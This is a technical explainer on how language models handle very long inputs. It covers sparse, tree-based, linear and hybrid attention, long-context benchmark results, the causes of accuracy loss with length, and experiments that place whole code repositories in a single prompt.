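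For an input of n tokens, the main attention now takes nk comparisons. At a million tokens that is 2 billion, about 240 times fewer than before. But the scorer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its compute remains proportional to n². Each comparison takes little compute because the scorer has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the scorer as needing an order of magnitude less compute than the main attention. If scoring a pair takes a tenth of the compute of attending to it, DSA reduces the attention work at a million tokens by a factor of 9.6, and the factor cannot exceed 10 at any length.

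At long lengths, selecting tokens takes most of the computation. Ramirez and colleagues, whose company sells a rival method, say that the scorer does more arithmetic than the sparse attention beyond about 52,000 tokens. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements near a million tokens in which layers of this kind spend 60 to 90 percent of their time on scoring. DSA also has to keep the keys and values of all n tokens, since any of them may be selected later.

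### Making the selection cheaper

Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 also use DeepSeek's DSA, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Adjacent layers in such models tend to pick many of the same tokens, so several methods let one layer reuse another's selection. *LiteTopK* (2026) instead combines scoring and selection in one program, so the chip doesn't have to write all the scores to its main memory. Like FlashAttention, this reduces memory traffic but not the number of comparisons.

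DeepSeek's later models also shorten the list that the scorer searches. They merge the keys and values of m neighbouring tokens into one entry, which leaves n/m entries to score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that compression and low-precision storage together reduce the key-value cache at a million tokens to about 2 percent of a common baseline with eight key-value heads of size 128, as in the Llama example.

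V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing most of them as 4-bit numbers. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, excluding the small sliding windows, compared with 328 kilobytes for Llama 3 70B. The cache for the 660,000-token library would take 587 megabytes instead of 216 gigabytes.

The model has 40 layers, and only some of them select which entries to attend to. In the upper half, the first of these layers scores every entry in the input. It keeps the best 512 for its own attention and passes on a larger pool (16,384 positions in DeepSeek's example). Later layers either choose their own 512 from this pool or reuse an earlier layer's choice. As a result, the arithmetic needed to write one token grows by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one in that comparison.

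The quadratic term remains even with the pool, because one layer in the upper half still scans everything for each new token, and the scorers in the lower half, which process the prompt, don't use the pool. DeepSeek has made the quadratic term very small, which may be all that matters at a million tokens.

Lufkin and colleagues, at the company Zyphra, tried to remove the n² term itself by arranging the keys in a tree. In one version, each group of four neighbouring keys gets a summary, each group of four summaries gets another, and so on for six levels, so each top-level summary covers 4,096 tokens. For each query, the method starts at the top, estimates how much attention each group should receive, and opens only the most promising groups until it reaches individual tokens. It can therefore skip a whole region after a single comparison. If the number of opened groups grows more slowly than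 the input, the total computation grows more slowly than n².

The researchers fitted the tree to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, without changing the model's own weights. On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tests of finding and combining facts in long text, the six-level version scored 93.3 percent and the original model scored 96.0 percent. The six-level version attended to between 1 and 6 percent of the cache. On reasoning and agentic coding, the two models' scores differed by no more than noise. The speed is less certain, because the researchers estimated it with a performance model and released no optimised software.

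Such a shortcut is not guaranteed to work on every input. Lufkin and colleagues point out that a sequence of random tokens, any of which a later question might ask for, would still require quadratic attention. This agrees with the worst-case bounds from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The method depends on ordinary text being more predictable than random tokens, which they checked mostly on novels.

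### Linear attention and hybrids

In linear attention, each head keeps a fixed-size matrix W as its memory instead of a growing list of keys and values. Multiplying W by a key returns a value. Each new token changes W slightly, so reading n tokens takes time proportional to n, and generating the next token takes as long after a million tokens as after a thousand.

Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi Linear model in 2025, is a recent form. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives its update for a token with key κ and value v:

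r = v − W D κ

W_new = W D + β r κᵀ

D is a diagonal matrix of forgetting factors, which lets some features of the memory fade faster than others. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method, uses one factor for the whole memory. W D κ is the value that the faded memory returns for this key, and r is the error in that value. The layer writes only this error into the matrix, with strength β. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the updated memory returns exactly v for this key.

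A matrix with 128 columns can hold exact values for at most 128 unrelated keys, and the library has 660,000 tokens, so the layer must lose most of what it reads or store it inexactly. The layer selects what to keep as it reads the code. If the prompt puts the repository first so that the provider can cache it, the details of the helper's faulty condition may already be lost when the layer reads the bug report. Ramirez and colleagues describe models of this type as strong at summarising and weak at reproducing exact details from earlier in the text.

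Most developers who use linear attention therefore build hybrids, which combine many linear-attention layers with a few full-attention layers. Examples include Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. The full-attention layers can look up exact tokens, but they also bring back quadratic growth in computation. Suppose one layer in four uses full attention and the token mixing in the other three takes almost no computation. With the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the hybrid needs about a third of the plain transformer's arithmetic at a million tokens and slightly more than a quarter at 10 million. The saving approaches a factor of four as the input grows, although the hybrid's total computation still grows with n². This contradicts Ramirez and colleagues, who argue that a hybrid's advantage shrinks towards nothing at great lengths.

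MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a hybrid of linear and full attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention in every layer of M2. According to Ramirez and colleagues, MiniMax's hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but then showed clear deficits at larger scale on multi-hop reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Following a function call from file to file requires this kind of reasoning. The software for caching and serving hybrids was also less mature. MiniMax has since developed a sparse method that selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens.

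The table shows how each method's attention computation per layer grows, ignoring constant factors. For the hybrid, it shows the average over layers, where f is the share of layers that use full attention.

| Method | Reading n tokens | Writing one more token | Keys and values stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | n² | n | n |
| Sliding window of w tokens | nw | w | w |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | nk, plus n² for the scorer | k, plus n for the scorer | n |
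| Tree search (Lufkin and colleagues) | between n and n² | less than n | n |
| Linear attention | n | constant | fixed-size memory |
| Hybrid | fn² + n | fn, plus a constant | fn, plus a fixed-size memory |

### SubQ Savant and Fern 0.1

Subquadratic says that SubQ Savant, its model with a 4-million-token window, avoids the quadratic term completely. Its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, chooses tokens by content, as DSA does, but the company says that the computation needed to choose them also grows only in proportion to n. It reports that one attention layer at 4 million tokens needs 575 times less arithmetic than with full attention. The selection method is a trade secret, and Ramirez and colleagues leave it out of their technical report.

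Savant's response times fit the claim. It returns its first token after 10.28 seconds for a million-token input and 45 seconds for 4 million, or 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If quadratic attention accounted for most of the time, the longer input would take up to 16 times as long on the same hardware.

Subquadratic reports that Savant scores 92.6 percent on RULER at 4 million tokens, and it lists no competing result at that length. It also reports that Savant scores 66.4 percent on DeepSWE, a test of agentic software engineering, below the 71.0 percent of Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* gives two scores for an earlier model on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find and combine several items in a long text. The research version scored 83, and the production version scored 65.9, which a third party verified. Customers could buy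 only the production version. Because the versions differ, the gap between their scores doesn't show that the company exaggerated.

Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page lists a price of 10 cents per million input tokens and 1 cent per million cached ones. At those prices, input for the 40-call session with an 800,000-token repository would cost 39 cents, compared with $14.24 on Claude Fable 5.2. That is also less than the $1.10 for the search agent on Claude. Searching the repository with Savant would cost about 2 cents, so searching is still about 17 times cheaper on the same model. But a developer who trusts Savant's answers might not mind a difference of about 37 cents.

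Fern 0.1, a model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, has a 10-million-token window, which Mirendil (2026) considers enough for days of an agent's work. Mirendil argues that a larger window lets a model read more documents, code and past interactions directly and rely less on external retrieval tools. 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, reported that Mirendil had confirmed the model's basic long-context ability with RULER and would publish full results later. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still described access to Fern as "coming soon", so outsiders have had little chance to test it.

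杨 also gives the window's size as 23 megabytes of code. That is about 2.3 characters per token and 46 characters per line, so the lines are ordinary in length but Fern divides them into unusually many tokens. By the four-character rule, 23 megabytes would be fewer than 6 million tokens. The amount of code a window holds is therefore a better basis for comparison than its token count.

### Selecting for every token, or once before reading

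A sparse model still selects which parts of the library to read, even with the whole library in its window. If k is 2,048, each token attends to 0.3 percent of the library in each layer, less than a third of what the ten retrieved pieces contain. But the model selects again for every token and in many of its layers. It can read the exporter while writing about it, then look up the helper when it reaches that call, even if the helper contains no words from the bug report. A retrieval step selects only once, using only the bug report, and in a single-shot call the model can't recover what that step left out.

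Lufkin and colleagues tested how risky it is to discard text early. In novels of about 260,000 tokens, they identified the small set of earlier tokens that received most of the attention from each later token. As they combined the sets for more later tokens, the union grew to cover nearly all of the earlier text, so a passage that is useless for one token can be important for another. However, the experiment measured attention in continuous prose, and repairing one fault may require far less of a repository than continuing a novel requires of its earlier chapters.

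A sparse model can also miss relevant text. Some questions need more than k tokens at once, such as whether any of 5,000 calls to a function passes the wrong argument. Ramirez and colleagues found that SubQ-1.1-Small's remaining RULER errors were concentrated in tasks that require broad coverage, such as counting frequent words. Distractors also compete for the k places, so many near-copies of the export code could push out the one that matters. In V4.1-Flash, if the first search in the upper half leaves a position out of the pool, later layers cannot select it for that token, although the next token gets a new pool.

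Compression can lose exact names. In *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2026) compressed each piece of code, up to 512 tokens long, into a single vector and gave a model 32 of these vectors instead of the text. Many of the model's failures were invented identifiers, because it couldn't reconstruct rare names from the vectors. One of their remedies was to list the names separately in up to 64 extra tokens. DeepSeek compresses differently and keeps recent tokens uncompressed in the sliding window, so its losses may be much smaller.

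Even a perfect scorer only reproduces the choices of full attention. *AttentionIndex* (2026), which approximates the selection to speed it up, defines recall as the share of the scorer's exhaustive top k that the faster method also finds. A method can reach 100 percent recall and still miss the faulty helper if the original scorer ranked it too low. Recall of the needed code must be measured separately, which is easier for a search step because it leaves a list of the files it chose. A sparse model makes thousands of selections while writing a single patch, and these are much harder to check when the patch is wrong.

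## How well models use long inputs

With full attention, a model that has the whole library in its window can look up any of the 660,000 tokens, including those in the faulty helper, but how reliably it does so depends on the task. Leading models can find a single planted sentence among a million tokens, but they often fail when they have to follow many changes or combine many lines, even if the input fills only part of the window.

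### What the tests ask

The best-known test, the needle in a haystack, dates from 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching them.

RULER, from 2024, adds harder tasks to the needle-in-a-haystack test. In some, the text contains several needles, and the model has to find all of them or only the one that belongs to a given key. In variable tracking, assignments such as x2 = x1 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that ends up with a certain value. In other tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words or answer a question using one or two of many documents.

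NoLiMa (2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share. Chroma, which makes retrieval software, gives an example in its report *Context Rot* (2025). The question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. By Chroma's count, 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need such outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as search. The CSV bug poses a similar problem, because the bug report and the paging helper share no distinctive words.

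Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) tests a model on a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times. The model must reproduce one of the earlier answers, such as the third poem on a given subject, and can identify it only by its order among the similar answers.

OOLONG (2025) gives the model a long list of short entries. The model has to assign each entry to a category and then answer a question about the totals, so the answer depends on nearly every line. AA-LCR's questions require reasoning across several documents. The benchmark had 100 questions at its release in 2025, each with about 100,000 tokens of documents.

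*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models often did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle of the input than when it was near either end, and this finding still shapes advice on how to arrange a prompt. The effect has largely disappeared for simple needles, which are short pieces of information placed in a long text for the model to find. In 2025, Chroma placed needles at 11 depths and found no notable difference in performance. Position still mattered when Chroma asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and models put the different word in the right place most often when it came early.

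### One item, every item, every pair

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that a model's effective context length can only be defined relative to a task. The paper sorts tasks by how the number of items the model must process grows with the length of the input. That number stays constant in a needle-in-a-haystack task, grows in proportion to the input in OOLONG, and grows with the square of the input in OOLONG-Pairs, the paper's variant that asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. In OOLONG-Pairs, 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 make almost two million.

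Questions about code fall into the same groups. Finding the paging helper requires the same number of items regardless of the repository's size. Checking whether any call to it passes a wrong argument requires more items as the repository grows, and finding every pair of functions that do the same job requires comparing every function with every other.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, on one task of each kind. They repeatedly doubled the input length, from 8,192 tokens to 1,048,576. GPT-5 accepts only 272,000 input tokens, so the plain model has no results at the two longest lengths, 524,288 and 1,048,576.

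| Task | Items the model must process | Plain GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle (from RULER) | constant | holds up as the input grows |
| OOLONG | grows with the input | declines; 44.0 percent at 131,000 tokens |
| OOLONG-Pairs | grows with the square of the input | declines soonest; F1 of 0.1 percent at 32,000 tokens |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a score near zero means the model listed almost none of the right pairs. An input of 32,000 tokens fills less than an eighth of GPT-5's window.

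Some of that failure may come from writing the answer rather than reading the input. The answer to a pairs question is a list that can be very long, and Zhang and colleagues say that a system has to assemble output beyond the length of a single answer to solve such tasks. The test also has only 20 questions. OOLONG is better evidence that reading is a problem, because its answers are short and GPT-5 still got more than half of its 50 questions wrong.

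The same experiment also tested scaffolds that keep the input outside the model and let the model write programs to process it. These scaffolds did much better on the two harder tasks, so the tasks are solvable, and the information GPT-5 needed was in its context window.

### The same question with more text around it

In OOLONG, a longer input also requires more work, so a lower score at greater length could reflect a harder problem. Chroma kept the question fixed and changed only the amount of text around the answer. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the answer at 11 positions, in 194,480 calls.

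The haystacks were essays by the programmer Paul Graham or research papers. For each kind, Chroma wrote one question and eight needles that answered it with varying directness. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how similar each needle was to the question. For the essays, similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 is the maximum. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all needles, and faster for the less similar ones. The stronger models had answered correctly at short lengths even with the least similar needles, so the added text caused their failures.

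Chroma then added distractors. The needle was the best writing tip received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One distractor was a tip from a college professor, and another was a tip from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. In a repair task, a confident wrong answer is worse, because a patch to the wrong exporter is hard to tell from a correct one.

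All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order. This is hard to explain, because a needle ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Source code is highly structured, but results from essays are not good evidence of how its structure affects a model.

Chroma ran the experiment closest to the choice between reading a whole repository and selecting parts of it. It gave models 306 questions from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Each question came with either a full prompt, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or a focused prompt of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the focused prompts. Thinking before answering helped with both, but the gap remained. Given a full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing, although the prompt included them.

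Chroma's business depends on developers selecting text before a model reads it, and this comparison favours selection. People had labelled the relevant parts in advance, so the focused prompts contained all the relevant text and almost nothing else. A real search step would miss some of the relevant text, so the gap between the focused and full prompts is the most that selection could gain on these questions with these models.

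### Length without distraction

A model that gets an answer wrong in a long text may have failed to find the evidence, or may have found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested for these two problems separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. They asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word in one run, and to solve the problem in a separate run.

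Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when filler text brought the input to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 percent lower than without the filler. On the simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, its score fell 59 points from a baseline of 96 within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell 8 points.

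Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, which reduced the harm but did not remove it. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This was the same text as in the short problem, but with a gap in the position numbers where the filler would have been. The table shows accuracy in percent with no gap and with a gap of 30,000 tokens.

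| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing short functions (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

For Mistral, 30,000 tokens is close to its limit of 32,000. For Llama it is less than a quarter of the window.

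Scores generally fell much less for larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. An Anthropic model of the same period dropped from 82.2 percent to 14.6 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for these closed models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim well for two small models from 2024, but only weakly for large ones.

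The paper also tests a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only what it copied. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5 percent to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it reached with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on one of RULER's question-answering tasks and between 0 and 2.6 points on another. Because the model selects the evidence itself, the remedy helps only if it copies the right passages, and would not help a model that overlooked the paging helper.

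### Scores from 2026

Newer models have improved, and the easier tests no longer distinguish between them. The table gives recent scores, in percent, and input lengths.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | 4 million | SubQ Savant 92.6 |
| GraphWalks, finding parents | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5 97.5, Claude Opus 4.8 83.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5 91.1, Claude Opus 4.8 85.9 |
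| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5 79.4, Claude Opus 4.8 68.1 |
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 | SubQ Savant 84.5, GPT-6 Luna 84.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 81.8, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 72.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million | SubQ Savant 68 |

In GraphWalks, the input is a list of links between nodes with meaningless names. One version asks which nodes link to a given node, which is like asking which functions in a repository call a given function. The other asks for a breadth-first search, in which the model follows links outward from a starting node, step by step. Agentpedia reports the scores from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at its highest effort setting and averaged the scores over five trials.

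At a million tokens, Mythos 5 does far better on the one-step question than on the search. Its search score falls by 11.7 points between 256,000 tokens and a million, compared with 17.8 for the older Opus 4.8. The decline is shrinking from one generation to the next, but it remained in June 2026. Chroma points out that a longer input in this test means a larger graph and a harder problem, so part of the decline comes from the test. Claude Fable 5.2 is two versions newer than Fable 5 and may do better.

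Subquadratic published the AA-LCR and LongBench v2 scores to advertise Savant. On AA-LCR, four of the five models score within 2.7 points of each other. Claude Haiku 5.5 comes within half a point of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AA-LCR but trails it by 11 points on the coding test DeepSWE, so AA-LCR is a poor guide to which model repairs software better. AA-LCR is no longer one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

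*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of decline. It tested 30 models on two abilities besides recall. In state tracking, the model reads a starting situation and a long series of changes, then must describe the final situation. In pattern learning, the model sees many examples of someone's behaviour, such as a chess player's games, and predicts their next choice, which should get easier with more examples.

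Yen and colleagues tested five closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 512,000 tokens as counted by Llama 3's tokenizer, which was often more than 600,000 by the models' own tokenizers. All five had nearly perfect scores on recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a simple guess. In one of these tasks, the input describes 100 tables with five cups each and a long series of swaps, and the model has to work out where three balls at one table have ended up. Random guessing gets about a fifth of the balls right.

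Yen and colleagues used open models to track how performance changed as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall barely changed, state tracking fell steadily, and pattern learning sometimes rose before falling. Some scores dropped by as much as 80 percent.

Two features of the test make the models look weaker than they would be in practice. Yen and colleagues told them not to use code for the state-tracking tasks, although a short program would track the cups perfectly, and they ran the closed models at medium effort. They also tested the closed models on only 50 examples per task, so scores near the middle of the scale can be off by about 7 points by chance. That is too much noise to rank similar models, but it can't explain why models with near-perfect recall score close to guessing.

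In one of the tasks, the model sees some files from real repositories and a long series of later changes, and has to write out a few lines as they stand after those changes. A model needs the same skill when its prompt keeps an outdated file in the cache and appends every patch. An agent can avoid the problem by opening the current file.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) also found that difficulty and length together affect performance. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The closed models did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed when the researchers made the tasks harder in ways other than adding length. A limit of 16,000 output tokens may have cut some of the models' reasoning short.

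Results from agents on long tasks are more reassuring. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when frequent compaction keeps their contexts short, even on long software tasks. Although this is usually an argument against long windows, shortening the contexts should have raised accuracy noticeably if long ones did serious damage on those tasks. Either the damage is small, or the summaries lose about as much accuracy as the shorter input gains.

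### Why performance falls

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the experiments support more than one. The simplest follows from the softmax. Suppose that one token matters and has a score of s, and that N other tokens all have a score of 0. The weight on the token that matters is then

eˢ / (eˢ + N).

With s = 10, the weight is 77 percent when there are 6,600 other tokens, as in the ten retrieved pieces, and 3 percent when there are 660,000, as in the whole library. To keep the same weight in an input a hundred times as long, the model has to raise the score by ln 100, or about 4.6. Models can evidently do this for needles, since they find them among a million tokens. It should be harder when the relevant text scores only slightly higher than the rest, which fits Chroma's result that accuracy falls more with input length when the needle is less similar to the question.

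Du and colleagues put 30,000 tokens of blank space before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. One plausible cause is that attention was spread more thinly over the longer input. Another is that runs of 30,000 spaces are very rare in training data, and models behave oddly when given them.

Sparse attention limits the number of tokens that share the attention weight, which may be why DeepSeek's model scored higher on AA-LCR after it was converted to sparse attention. But the extra training during the conversion could explain the gain by itself.

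Distractors are the best-established cause of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy fell as Chroma added them one at a time. They do more harm than the formula suggests, since a near-copy of the right passage has a score close to that of the passage itself, and a repository contains many near-copies. But distractors can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell with blank space and with masked filler.

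The results with masked filler point to position encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Llama and Mistral rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. In the masked experiment, the small models read the same words as in the short problem and only the distances between them changed, so the filler could not distract the models or spread their attention over more tokens.

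Du and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in training. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens at a distance of d. In a text of 128,000 tokens, 127,000 pairs lie 1,000 tokens apart, but only 1,000 pairs lie 127,000 apart. Most texts are too short to contain any pairs that far apart. Training therefore includes very few examples that relate a function call to a definition hundreds of thousands of tokens away. Developers can extend a model's window after training by rescaling the rotations, as Chroma did to run Qwen models at 131,072 tokens instead of 32,768. The model then accepts longer inputs without having been trained on them.

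Training on more long texts should help, and the smaller losses of large commercial models in Du's experiments may partly reflect such training. But those models also differ in size and in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the length of the training window. The best window was longer for test sets with longer texts, which supports the idea that models need training at the lengths they will be used on. However, the best results generally came at intermediate lengths, and performance levelled off or began to fall once the training window reached about 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts. Training a model for whole repositories may therefore reduce its quality somewhat on short prompts, although the paper describes the relationship as approximate.

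Later training in following instructions and reasoning can also make models worse at using long inputs. In the LEAPS tests, the thinking versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron scored up to one standard deviation below their base models. Doubling the thinking budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not improve scores further. Many models tried to write out every change in order and ran out of tokens. One Qwen model had reached swap 817 when its budget ended. If a swap takes about a dozen tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains more than 10,000 swaps, but only about a hundred of them concern the table in the question. A model that picked those out first would have had enough tokens to follow them all.

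## Experiments that put whole repositories in the prompt

To repair a bug from one long prompt, a model has to find the faulty code, understand how it works with other files and write a patch that passes the tests. The success rate depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro repaired 38 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one prompt design, more than an agent running on the same model. With another design, it repaired at most 6 percent of a different set of real bugs, although every prompt contained the files that needed changing.

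### A long prompt in place of a scaffold

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, tested how much of an agent's scaffold is necessary. An agent explores a repository as if only part of it were available at a time, but in SWE-bench Verified all the code is available from the start. They therefore removed the tools and the search loop, and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted 2 million tokens, the code and the bug report in one call. They prompted the model to reason about where the fault was, copy out the relevant code, reason about the repair, and write the patch as blocks of old text with their replacements.

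Five of the benchmark's twelve projects exceeded the 2-million-token limit, and most of the 500 tasks come from those five. *Stratum* (2026) puts one of the twelve, the web framework Django, at 6.2 million tokens. Only 21.2 percent of the tasks had a repository that fit. After Jiang and colleagues removed tests, files in other languages, comments and docstrings (descriptions inside the code), 85.0 percent did. For the rest, Gemini ranked files and folders using only their names and the bug report, and a script added files in that order until the prompt was full. Recall of the files that needed changing was 98.8 percent. So the method still selects files, but only to discard the obviously irrelevant ones, and it leaves the model to find the fault.

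The model wrote eight patches for each task without access to any test results. A program then ran tests on the patches, including new tests meant to reproduce the bug, and chose one patch by majority vote.

Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two scaffolds. Agentless takes a model through the fixed steps of locating the fault, writing patches and testing them, and it chose from eight patches. CodeAct, from the open-source project OpenHands, is an agent with tools and up to 60 rounds of action and result, and it made one attempt per task. The table gives resolve rates in percent and the average cost per task.

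| Model | Long prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Average cost | $2.60 | $0.25 | $0.87 |

The 19-point lead over CodeAct on Gemini 1.5 Pro overstates the advantage of the long prompt. Scaffolds often depend on the behavior of the model their developers had in mind. Agentless scored only 11.0 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues adapted it, and they did not adapt CodeAct in a similar way. The long-prompt method also benefited from selecting one of eight patches. Without that step, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32 percent of a random sample of 100 tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three methods score within five points of each other, and an agent running on a stronger coding model has the best result in the table.

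With the same Gemini model, the long prompt matched the scaffolds but cost three times as much as the agent and ten times as much as Agentless. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut the cost of each later question about the same code to about $0.73. But the benchmark's tasks come from different versions of each project, so few could share a cache.

Jiang and colleagues also used the long prompt only to find files. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the code and named six files, and a second call received only those. The resolve rate was 39.2 percent when Gemini also wrote the patch, almost the same as with one call, and 48.6 percent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote it. Gemini failed to locate the right files in 75 tasks, compared with 88 for the search in Agentless, which combines a model's choice with a ranking by similarity of meaning. A model with a long window can therefore select files well,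 though at a high cost, for another model that writes better code.

An earlier trial found a limit to this approach. Sourcegraph's *Toward infinite context for code* compares the September 2024 version of the company's coding assistant, Cody, with a version that gave Gemini 1.5 Flash up to a million tokens. On technical questions about codebases, the long-context version included more of the essential facts and made fewer false statements. In codebases under 4 megabytes, it did as well as searching nearby files, but in larger ones it missed facts in distant folders. At four characters per token, 4 megabytes is about a million tokens, so it began missing these facts at roughly the size where the code no longer fit in the window. Caching cut the wait for the first word of an answer from 30–40 seconds to about 5. Sourcegraph sells code search and ran the trial with Google, so it had a commercial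 interest in finding that both search and long windows are useful.

### Questions about a repository

Answering questions about code is a cleaner test of reading because it requires no patch. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) has 443 four-option multiple-choice questions based on discussions in 98 public Python projects. Each prompt contained the full repository, with files in alphabetical order. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten models.

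| Input length in tokens | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Scout | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| 64,000 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 65.8 |
| 128,000 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| 256,000 | 72.3 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| 512,000 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 | – | 70.2 |
| 1 million | 80.0 | 69.8 | 76.0 | – | 40.0 |

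Only the score of Qwen2.5, the smallest of these models, clearly collapsed at a million tokens. Each length has its own repositories and questions, so a change in a model's score from one length to the next may reflect easier or harder questions. With only 50 questions at a million tokens, a score can also be off by six or seven points by chance. Still, GPT-4.1 showed no sign of trouble with the longest inputs.

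Multiple choice makes the task easier, because the model can look for code that matches one of the options. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) removed the options and had another model judge the free answers. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped from 80.5 percent to 42.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped from 77.0 to 53.1 percent at the same length, and from 76.6 to 44.7 percent at 512,000 tokens. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the model can no longer guess among the options or use them to tell what kind of answer is expected. But programmers who ask about a repository don't supply answer options, so the lower scores are closer to ordinary use.

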